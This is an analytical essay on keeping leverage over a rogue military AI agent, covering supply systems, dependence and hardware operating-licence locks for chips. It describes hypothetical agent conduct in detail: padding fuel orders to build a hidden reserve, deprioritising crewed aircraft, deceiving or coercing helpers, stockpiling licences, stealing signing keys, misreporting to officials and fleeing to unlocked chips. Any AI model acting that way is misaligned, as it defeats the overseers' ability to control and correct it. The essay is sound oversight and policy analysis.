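A rogue military agent could salvage on a smaller scale. Armies already keep old aircraft flying with parts from other aircraft, and an agent with a warehouse of damaged drones could do the same if it had robots that could take them apart. It could also use the electricity grid and factories of a functioning society, as long as it could get someone to work for it.

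### Human hands without the state's consent

Cotra asked Lee about a weaker milestone, in which a thousand unskilled people wear head cameras and earpieces and do the remaining physical work as an AI directs them. He agreed something like this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people, because the jobs are scattered. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the 1% of the work its machines can't do, that person has to be in Chile. He also hoped people wouldn't put up with it.

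Software already directs warehouse workers to shelves through headsets. The more expertise such software supplies, the more easily someone who has never repaired an engine could replace a mechanic who refuses to work. This works less well for jobs that depend on touch and experience.

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems also need tens of millions of people. She would worry much more if that fell to thousands or hundreds, because an AI might then need only people it had coerced or who had willingly changed sides. Both forecasters are thinking of a whole civilisation. An agent that wanted to keep a drone battalion going for two months, with spare parts already in stock, might need only about a dozen people, as many as work in a Ukrainian repair workshop.

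Those people might work for the agent for several reasons, and the state would have to respond to each differently. If the agent pays them, the state can freeze the accounts and prosecute anyone who takes the money. If the agent has deceived them with fake orders from headquarters, they will probably stop once they learn the truth, but the state has to reach them through a channel that the agent doesn't control. If the agent threatens them with its drones, they may need protection before they dare to stop. Loyal helpers would be the hardest to win back. They might believe that the government is in the wrong, or that the agent is keeping their town safe.

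The more people an agent needs, the harder its plans are to hide. If each person has a 1% chance of reporting the agent, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 11% with 12 people, 63% with 100 and almost 100% with 1,000. Heninger similarly says that an AI would find it much harder to persuade everyone with the skills it needs than a small group of its own choosing. Automation therefore helps a rogue agent well before it replaces every worker, because a smaller staff is easier to pay, fool or frighten. An agent that threatened people openly would need less secrecy, but the state would then know about it.

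### An agent inside the supply system

An AI agent whose job was to run supply wouldn't have to recruit anybody. Suppose it orders the parts, assigns the fuel and schedules the repairs. A driver told to take 5,000 litres of fuel to a depot could refuse, but has no reason to, because the delivery is ordinary work and the order is genuine in the sense that the army's own system issued it.

China's armed forces are integrating AI into logistics to supply units faster and over longer distances. The Strategist describes this as a weakness in a major war. The system relies heavily on civilian software and commercial suppliers, and an enemy who broke into it could corrupt schedules, delay shipments and cause failures that spread from unit to unit. Its forecasts are based on peacetime data, so they may be wrong when roads are cut and units use ammunition at unfamiliar rates. Chinese military publications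 also warn about such risks.

That analysis is about enemies, who would have to break into the system before they could change a schedule. A misaligned agent running the system would already have permission to change it. Staff might blame the odd results on wartime confusion or bad forecasts. If they became suspicious, they could find it hard to work around the agent, because rigid command structures require several layers of approval before a Chinese unit can use another method of supply. There are no reports that China's logistics software has behaved this way.

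Small distortions in fuel orders could add up. Suppose that 50 drone units each use about 1,000 litres of fuel a day, and an agent adds 5% to every order. After 60 days it has 150,000 litres in reserve, or about five tanker loads. A storekeeper wouldn't notice an extra 50 litres if a unit's daily use normally varies by 10%, but an auditor who added up all the records easily could. Over 3,000 daily records, independent variation of 10% averages out to about 0.2%, so a steady excess of 5% would stand out. The auditor would need fuel-meter readings that the agent can't edit.

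An agent in charge of repairs could also weaken the state's alternatives. It might put crewed aircraft at the back of the repair queue, each time for a plausible reason, until the army had few left to use instead of drones. It could do this without planning to. If its training rewarded sorties per repair hour, and drones were quicker to fix, it would favour drones.

Automated logistics could also help the state. A ministry that controlled the system could block every delivery to a suspect unit with one instruction, without having to persuade the drivers. This is a good reason to keep the agent that runs the supplies separate from the agents that use them, and to train it differently so that they are less likely to share a fault.

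### Which side needs the other more

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that dependence on automation reinforces itself. When AI sets the pace of work, an organisation needs more AI to keep up. People gradually lose the skills to take over again, and switching the systems off becomes as disruptive as shutting down a power grid. A government would feel that it had to keep its armed forces automated, because removing AI would leave the country outmatched. In their account, control passes to AI through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", without any AI having to seize power.

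The argument is a forecast, without measurements of how fast this happens. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic partly supports it. The armed forces replaced Claude with other models, which made them less dependent on one company but no less dependent on AI. Evidence against the argument is that armies sometimes preserve old skills on purpose. The US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars in 2015, partly because satellite navigation might fail. Such training takes time every year, though, and a government under pressure to save money may drop it again.

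The state loses some of its advantage over the agent, in Emerson's sense, when robots need fewer mechanics, because the agent then depends less on the state. It also loses some when its army forgets how to plan without software and comes to depend more on the agent. The army could lose this skill long before robots replace its mechanics, because the loss doesn't require any advance in robotics. It could then rely entirely on an agent that still needed thousands of people to keep it running.

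In her newsletter, Cotra defines "parity" as the point when removing the AI from an industry would reduce output more than removing the people would. "Supremacy" comes later, when people only get in the way. She thinks that by then every country would rely wholly on an automated military, and that AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to.

An AI agent could have the stronger bargaining position well before it and the army depend on each other equally, because the army may be hurt sooner if they stop cooperating. Suppose the army would immediately lose 30% of its fighting strength without the agent, while the agent would lose everything without human labour, but only after a month, when its stocks ran out. The agent depends more on people than they do on it, but in the middle of an enemy offensive the army may still have to give in first.

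A foreign supplier could, without weakening its own defences, stop selling to an army that had lost control of its agent. China, for example, could stop selling it magnets. But if the army had a year's supply in its warehouses and the agent could get at them, the agent could keep building drones for another year.

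## Can locks built into chips restore leverage?

A state that is losing its hold over an agent's fuel, parts and repairs could deliberately create a new dependence by running the agent on chips with a hardware lock, a mechanism inside the chip that limits what it does unless certain conditions hold. For example, the chips could stop working unless somebody renews a permission every few days. Producing the permission takes almost no resources. If the lock is sound, only the authority that holds the key can produce it, so the agent would have, in Emerson's terms, no other source.

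### How an operating licence works

The permission is an operating licence. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, sets out the steps:

1. The chip generates a fresh random number, called a challenge, and sends it to the authority, usually through whoever runs the chip.
2. If the authority wants the chip to keep working, it signs the number with a secret key that it stores elsewhere. The signed number is the licence.
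3. The chip checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has wired into the circuit. A public key can confirm a signature but can't create one, so taking the chip apart doesn't help a thief forge a licence.
4. If the signature is genuine, the chip adds a set amount to a counter.
5. The counter goes down with every operation, and when it reaches zero the chip stops.

Each challenge is 128 bits long, so it will practically never repeat, and a recording of an old licence is useless.

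The authority stops a chip by declining to sign its next licence, and cannot order it to stop at once. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, call withholding licences the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because whoever controls a chip could block a signal telling it to stop. A misaligned agent that controlled its own radio could also block such a signal, but it would gain nothing by blocking licences, because the chip stops without them.

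The counter in Petrie's design starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a robot that switched off its computer to save its battery would need a new licence before it could fight again. The counter also measures operations rather than time, so an agent could stretch a licence by computing less. A licence that lasts 14 days at full speed would last 140 days at a tenth of the speed. An army that wanted the licence to end on a fixed date would have to add a clock, which an attacker could also tamper with.

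### From existing chips to new ones

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security proposed chips that would run only with a valid operating licence, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Versions of the technology already existed, but the centre said they would need hardening against sophisticated attacks. It also thought the countries with access to cutting-edge AI chips would have to coordinate so that all such chips had the lock.

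The quickest way to build such a lock is in firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a chip. Petrie earlier proposed doing this with security hardware that chips already contain. But an attacker with good equipment may need to defeat only one check.

His 2025 design therefore spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each one checks its own licences and controls a simple but necessary operation, such as adding numbers or passing data along. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. If an attacker could bypass a single block 99.9% of the time without damaging the chip, and the attempts were independent, the chance of bypassing all 10,000 would be about 1 in 22,000. Those odds don't apply if the attacker finds a flaw that all the blocks share, so Petrie suggests mixing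 several designs, including one that uses no cryptography.

Petrie and colleagues propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which would seal an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, that monitors all data going in and out. Besides switching the AI chip on and off, the guarantee processor could report what the chip has been doing or enforce rules, such as running a powerful model only with particular safeguards. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could destroy the AI chip by blowing thousands of tiny fuses. The guarantee processor might have to install new firmware about every three months to keep the chip working.

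Location verification is much simpler. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the usual method, in which a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal and the chip replies with proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away.

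| Mechanism | What it would let a state do | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Find out roughly where chips are | Demonstrated on Nvidia H100s |
| Operating licence, as proposed in 2024 | Stop chips by not renewing | Some parts exist but need hardening |
| Licence check in firmware | The same, on existing security hardware | Proposed design |
| Thousands of security blocks | The same, with much better protection against tampering | Design with no reported prototype |
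| FlexHEGs | Stop chips, or limit them to approved models and uses | Design, with some parts in commercial use |

Google already tracks its own AI chips for security purposes, according to two sources in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. Stronger locks are years away; Petrie says new hardware typically takes years to design and manufacture, and longer to displace older chips. Petrie and colleagues also expect the physical security and checking methods for flexHEGs to take several years.

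Most of these designs assume that the owner of the chip wants to break the lock. Petrie's main case is a secret project with a budget of $1 billion that tries to unlock at least 10,000 chips. A state that locked its own agent would own the chips and want the locks to work, and its opponent, if any, would be the software running on them. An agent can't cut a circuit with an ion beam unless it has people or robots in a laboratory to help. It might instead trick the officials who sign the licences, steal the key from their computers or move to chips that have no lock, and thousands of security blocks would not prevent any of these.

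### How long should a licence last?

Suppose the planning agent of the invented drone unit runs on locked chips, and the unit has drones, parts and power for 30 days. Its army expects jamming, so it wants the unit to be able to fight for 14 days without contact. The licence must therefore last 14 days, and the agent could keep running for up to 14 days after the authority refuses to renew the licence. This cuts the unit's endurance from 30 days to 14. No threat could work at 30 days, but at 14 days the agent complies if it estimates the chance of a cut-off at 0.69 or more.

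The table applies the same formula to other licences. The last column assumes the agent estimates a 0.2 chance of losing its licence even if it obeys.

| Length of licence | Chance of a cut-off needed, no doubt | Chance needed, some doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| 7 days | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 14 days | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| 21 days | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| 30 days, or no lock | No threat suffices | No threat suffices |

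These figures assume that the agent has just renewed its licence when the refusal comes. An agent with foresight would try to ensure this by requesting a renewal every day. In Petrie's design each new licence adds to the counter, so an agent that received a 14-day licence every day would have about 130 days in reserve after ten days. To prevent this, the authority should grant only as much as the unit has used since the last renewal.

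Short licences reduce an army's fighting power. If an enemy cuts a unit off from headquarters for five days, a unit with a 3-day licence is idle for two of them, while one with a 14-day licence can keep fighting. These accidental shutdowns barely weaken the threat to withhold renewal, because they stop a defiant unit as often as an obedient one. But an enemy who learns the length of the licence knows how long to jam communications to shut the unit down.

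Renewal also needs messages in both directions, whereas a drone can receive a recall order without transmitting. Petrie estimates that the challenges from one chip total about 10 kilobytes. At 100 bits a second, the rate assumed earlier for a signal that is hard to jam, sending them would take over 13 minutes and could give away the unit's position. He suggests satellite links or even carrying the data on a storage device as a backup.

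The lock would do more to restore the state's leverage than to limit the damage. The force in the earlier depot example made 100 hits a day, and 2,000 in total before its drones ran out. If its planning agent had 14 days left on its licence, the force would still make 1,400 hits. A 3-day licence would reduce this to 300, though an agent that expected to be refused renewal might launch the drones faster. The state would still need to secure the depot.

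A long licence can help with coercion because the authority can't recall it after issuing it. A 14-day licence therefore commits the state to supplying computing for 14 days, and an agent that doubts the state's good faith might accept a longer licence as part of a bargain. However, the state could still withhold the agent's fuel, and the agent could use the extra days to defy the state.

Licences that expire also mean that a model stops running if officials do nothing. The Pentagon took 220 days to stop using Claude because people had to act to remove it. If the model had needed a new licence every 14 days, someone would have had to sign about 16 to keep it running that long. Officials would probably have signed, since the President's order allowed a phase-out and the forces were at war. But each time, someone would have had to decide to keep the model, and the signature would have recorded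 who decided. This benefit would disappear if the army let software sign the renewals automatically.

A chip need not shut down completely when its licence expires. Petrie and colleagues describe a "baseline ruleset" that would always allow some harmless work. On a drone, the baseline might allow only a program that flies it home and lands it. A lapse would then do the army less harm, so it could accept shorter licences. But nobody could reliably fix a flaw in the baseline later, because a chip that can fall back on it can also keep running without updates.

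### Promises between rival states

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) is mainly about data centres but also covers weapons. The aim is to let rival states make promises that each can check. Two states might want to show each other that their drones attack only with some kind of human involvement, or that the drones follow certain laws of war. Such assurances could reduce the risk that machines escalate a conflict by accident.

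A guarantee processor in a drone could report how its owner has configured the drone, but the owner could stop the reports at any moment, most likely at the start of a war. Aarne and Petrie think the arrangement might still last if both sides want it and each can stop reporting if the other does. A lock that enforced the rule would also constrain the drone's future behaviour.

They call this idea "still quite speculative" and leave several questions open. Somebody would have to turn an arms control commitment into a rule that a chip can check without revealing other facts about the weapon. The locked chip would also have to be so closely integrated with the drone that the army using it couldn't swap the chip for an unlocked one when war came. Foreign inspectors would have to confirm this without learning how the rest of the drone works.

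Civilian chips would be hard to lock against military use. Aarne and Petrie point out that a chip can hardly detect whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs.

Aarne and Petrie also discuss sovereignty guarantees, by which a state that leads in AI would assure others that it won't use its lead to overpower them. It could promise not to develop technology that would undermine their nuclear deterrents, such as highly advanced missile defence. Verifying that promise would eventually require monitoring the state's whole research system. Or it could promise not to deploy powerful non-nuclear weapons for attack. Locked chips might then help to show that a drone run by a language model had been trained to refuse offensive missions. Aarne and Petrie rank this among their most speculative ideas, and they admit it is hard to say which strikes on enemy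 territory would count as defence.

A state that is behind may not accept such promises, because its rival would meanwhile keep growing richer and more advanced. It might prefer a veto, with each bloc able to refuse licences for much of the other's AI computing. The authors don't expect states to use this veto regularly, but think it would help the weaker side negotiate a slowdown or a share of the technology. The veto would use control over supply to put pressure on governments, so it doesn't depend on whether an AI agent responds to threats.

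In a footnote to the same work, Aarne and Petrie observe that if a country's military consists largely of AI, whoever controls those systems controls the country in practice. Locks could therefore help keep the armed forces under civilian command, even if no foreign government ever inspected the locks. For a state worried about its own agents, this point may matter more than any of the treaties.

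### Chips without locks

Most schemes would leave out the small chips in drones. Aarne and Petrie want to cover the most powerful chips in data centres. They think officials can define these chips well enough, because widespread smuggling replaced legal workarounds after the United States tightened its export definitions in October 2023. They would probably exempt even the best gaming processors, as long as nobody collected them in large numbers. The Jetson computers from the Zaporizhzhia drones are far weaker than those processors.

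A lock would fit on a small chip. Nvidia's Orin processor has about 17 billion transistors, and 1,000 security blocks would take up about 0.2% of it. An army could order such chips for its own drones without waiting for an international scheme. But on a small drone, a licence or timer would add little to the limit the battery already sets. The army would gain more by locking the agent that sends the drones, or the computers of larger vehicles.

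Existing chips are a harder problem. Aarne and Petrie suggest a census based on manufacturers' records, followed by a recall of some chips to add the new mechanism. They expect to find the vast majority, since fairly few companies hold them, but accept that it would be very hard to prove that a government had no secret data centre. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If this continued and every new chip had a lock, locked chips would provide half the total after ten months and seven-eighths after 30. But many of the unlocked chips would keep working for years, and an agent that needs eight processors could run on a tiny fraction of them.

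One reply is to stop the agent from reaching those chips. Aarne and Petrie describe a group of flexHEG devices that would encrypt a model so that only other approved devices could run it. The agent could then make copies inside the group but not outside it, and every copy would need a licence.

The wall that keeps a model from leaving the chips has to be much more reliable than the locks. An attacker who unlocks one chip in 10,000 gains very little computing power, but Aarne and Petrie warn that one compromised device may be enough to extract a model. If each of 10,000 chips has a 1 in 100,000 chance of letting the model out, the chance that at least one does so is almost 10%. The wall also cannot contain a model that already has copies elsewhere.

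### Stealing, blocking and holding the key

An enemy who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licences, for example to use captured equipment. The enemy couldn't use the key to shut down the army's own equipment, because a chip with a valid licence doesn't accept orders to stop. The key would be more useful to a misaligned agent, which could renew its own licence forever.

To disarm the army through its locks, the enemy would have to destroy every copy of the key or block renewals until the licences expired. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places, strict physical security and different keys for different batches of chips. Each extra backup makes the key harder to destroy but adds another place from which it could be stolen.

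Requiring signatures from some but not all of a group of officials makes it harder for the agent to get a licence by deception and for an enemy to stop renewals. Suppose five officials each hold a key, and a forged request has a 10% chance of fooling each one, independently. If any one signature is enough, the agent has a 41% chance of getting a licence. If all five must sign, the chance falls to 1 in 100,000, but the death or refusal of one official stops every renewal. If any three signatures are enough, the chance is 0.9%, and an enemy would have to eliminate three officials to stop renewals. A forgery good enough to fool one official may well fool the others too, so at least one of them should check requests through a channel that the agent can't reach.

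International schemes may need a different rule. Aarne and Petrie suggest that, to prevent abuse, a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep chips running. All those states would then have to agree before anyone could disable a country's chips. The same rule would also help a misaligned agent, which would need to win over only one of them.

Within a country, whoever holds the keys gains power over the armed forces. A president who expected a conflict with parliament could let the licences of certain units lapse, much as a ruler who fears a coup withholds ammunition. Giving one of the keys to a court or a parliamentary committee would make this harder, but might delay renewals in an emergency. If the chips come from abroad, a foreign government may hold the keys, and the buyer would then have less control over its own system than Poland hopes to have over Maven.

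The lock could also contain a hidden flaw. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors examine a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If somebody had tampered with 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of examining at least one. With ten bad devices, the chance would be only 1%, so the method is better at preventing large-scale sabotage than at protecting a single command centre.

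### The precedent of nuclear locks

States have locked their own weapons before. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces in Europe. Small groups of American soldiers guarded some of these weapons on allied bases, where an ally might have seized one or an officer might have used one without permission. Later versions of the lock disable the weapon after several wrong codes.

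Permissive action links show that armed forces can accept locks on their most important weapons, but that they resist locks that might stop them from fighting. For decades the US Navy kept such locks off its submarine missiles, partly because a submarine might not be able to receive a code in wartime. Britain relied on the discipline of its officers instead. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, claimed that the US Air Force kept the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that the codes couldn't delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

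An army could do the same with AI licences by issuing them for a year at a time or exempting its best units. Unlike a nuclear weapon, an ordinary drone unit is used every day, so its commander would feel the effects of a lapsed licence much sooner.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in other ways. An army can keep a nuclear weapon locked until the moment of use because it hopes never to use it. A chip with an operating licence is unlocked most of the time, which allows the 14 days of possible defiance. A technician can also replace a drone's locked computer in minutes, whereas a thief who can't unlock a warhead has no easy way to get another.

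The designers of nuclear locks were also worried about people. A warhead makes no plans and can't talk to the officials who hold its codes, but a planning agent may write the reports that officials use to decide whether to renew. It could make its conduct look better than it was or the enemy seem closer than it is.

A lock on the explosive would copy the nuclear arrangement more closely than a lock on the processor. If every drone's fuse needed a code before launch, an agent couldn't arm the drones by moving to another chip, and the lock would still work if someone had replaced the drone's computer. But a secure code for each fuse would add a lot of work for an army that uses drones as fast as Ukraine's does. Soldiers under attack might also write the codes on the drones.

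### The Chip Security Act

No law requires operating licences for AI chips. Members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting American chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026 by 42 votes to 0. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the approved version did not require location tracking or remote shutdown and let companies count existing security practices towards the requirements.

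The latest version of the Act may be somewhat stricter. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that it would tell the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill. According to unnamed sources, his was the last approval it needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law, but as of 4 December it had not.

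Even then, location tracking would only help officials find chips. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) notes that nobody could use it to disable a missing chip. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist who co-sponsors the Act, says that next year he will propose operating licences for advanced processors. He had already suggested in 2025 that chips without a proper licence shouldn't start up. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* judged such a lock much harder to build than location tracking.

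Nvidia has opposed any kill switch. In August 2025, it said that its products had no backdoors and that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Taipei Times, 2025). An operating licence wouldn't have to be secret, since Petrie and colleagues want anyone to be able to inspect the design. But Nvidia's wider worry about vulnerabilities still applies because, as Petrie acknowledges, a fault in the lock could stop legitimate work.

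Nvidia has changed its position on location tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately that of course they could meet the requirements, though they never put this in writing and the company hasn't confirmed it. On 30 November, two days before its chief executive was due to start answering lawmakers' questions, Nvidia announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* says the software checks the identity and location of chips and already covers more than 100,000 processors.

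A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed as unfounded the spying allegations that brought the Act new support in November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). His remarks did not address the Act itself. Tom's Hardware's *US senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports* mentions that China had already become wary when it suspected that Nvidia's chips contained tracking technology. China would have even more reason to keep chips with an American licence out of its weapons, because Washington could disable the chips by letting the licence lapse.

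Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs that distrust each other could each build one of two security processors for the same device. The device would lock if the processors' outputs differed, so neither bloc could use a hidden backdoor alone. China and the United States would still have to agree on the rules and on who could issue licences.

The Chip Security Act covers exports, so it would not put locks on the American military's own systems. The Pentagon could do so by contracting to buy only locked chips for its planning agents. Petrie and colleagues recommend a more modest start: when governments buy chips for high-security uses, they would require tamper protection and a way to verify a chip's activity, unless this seriously hampered the purchases.
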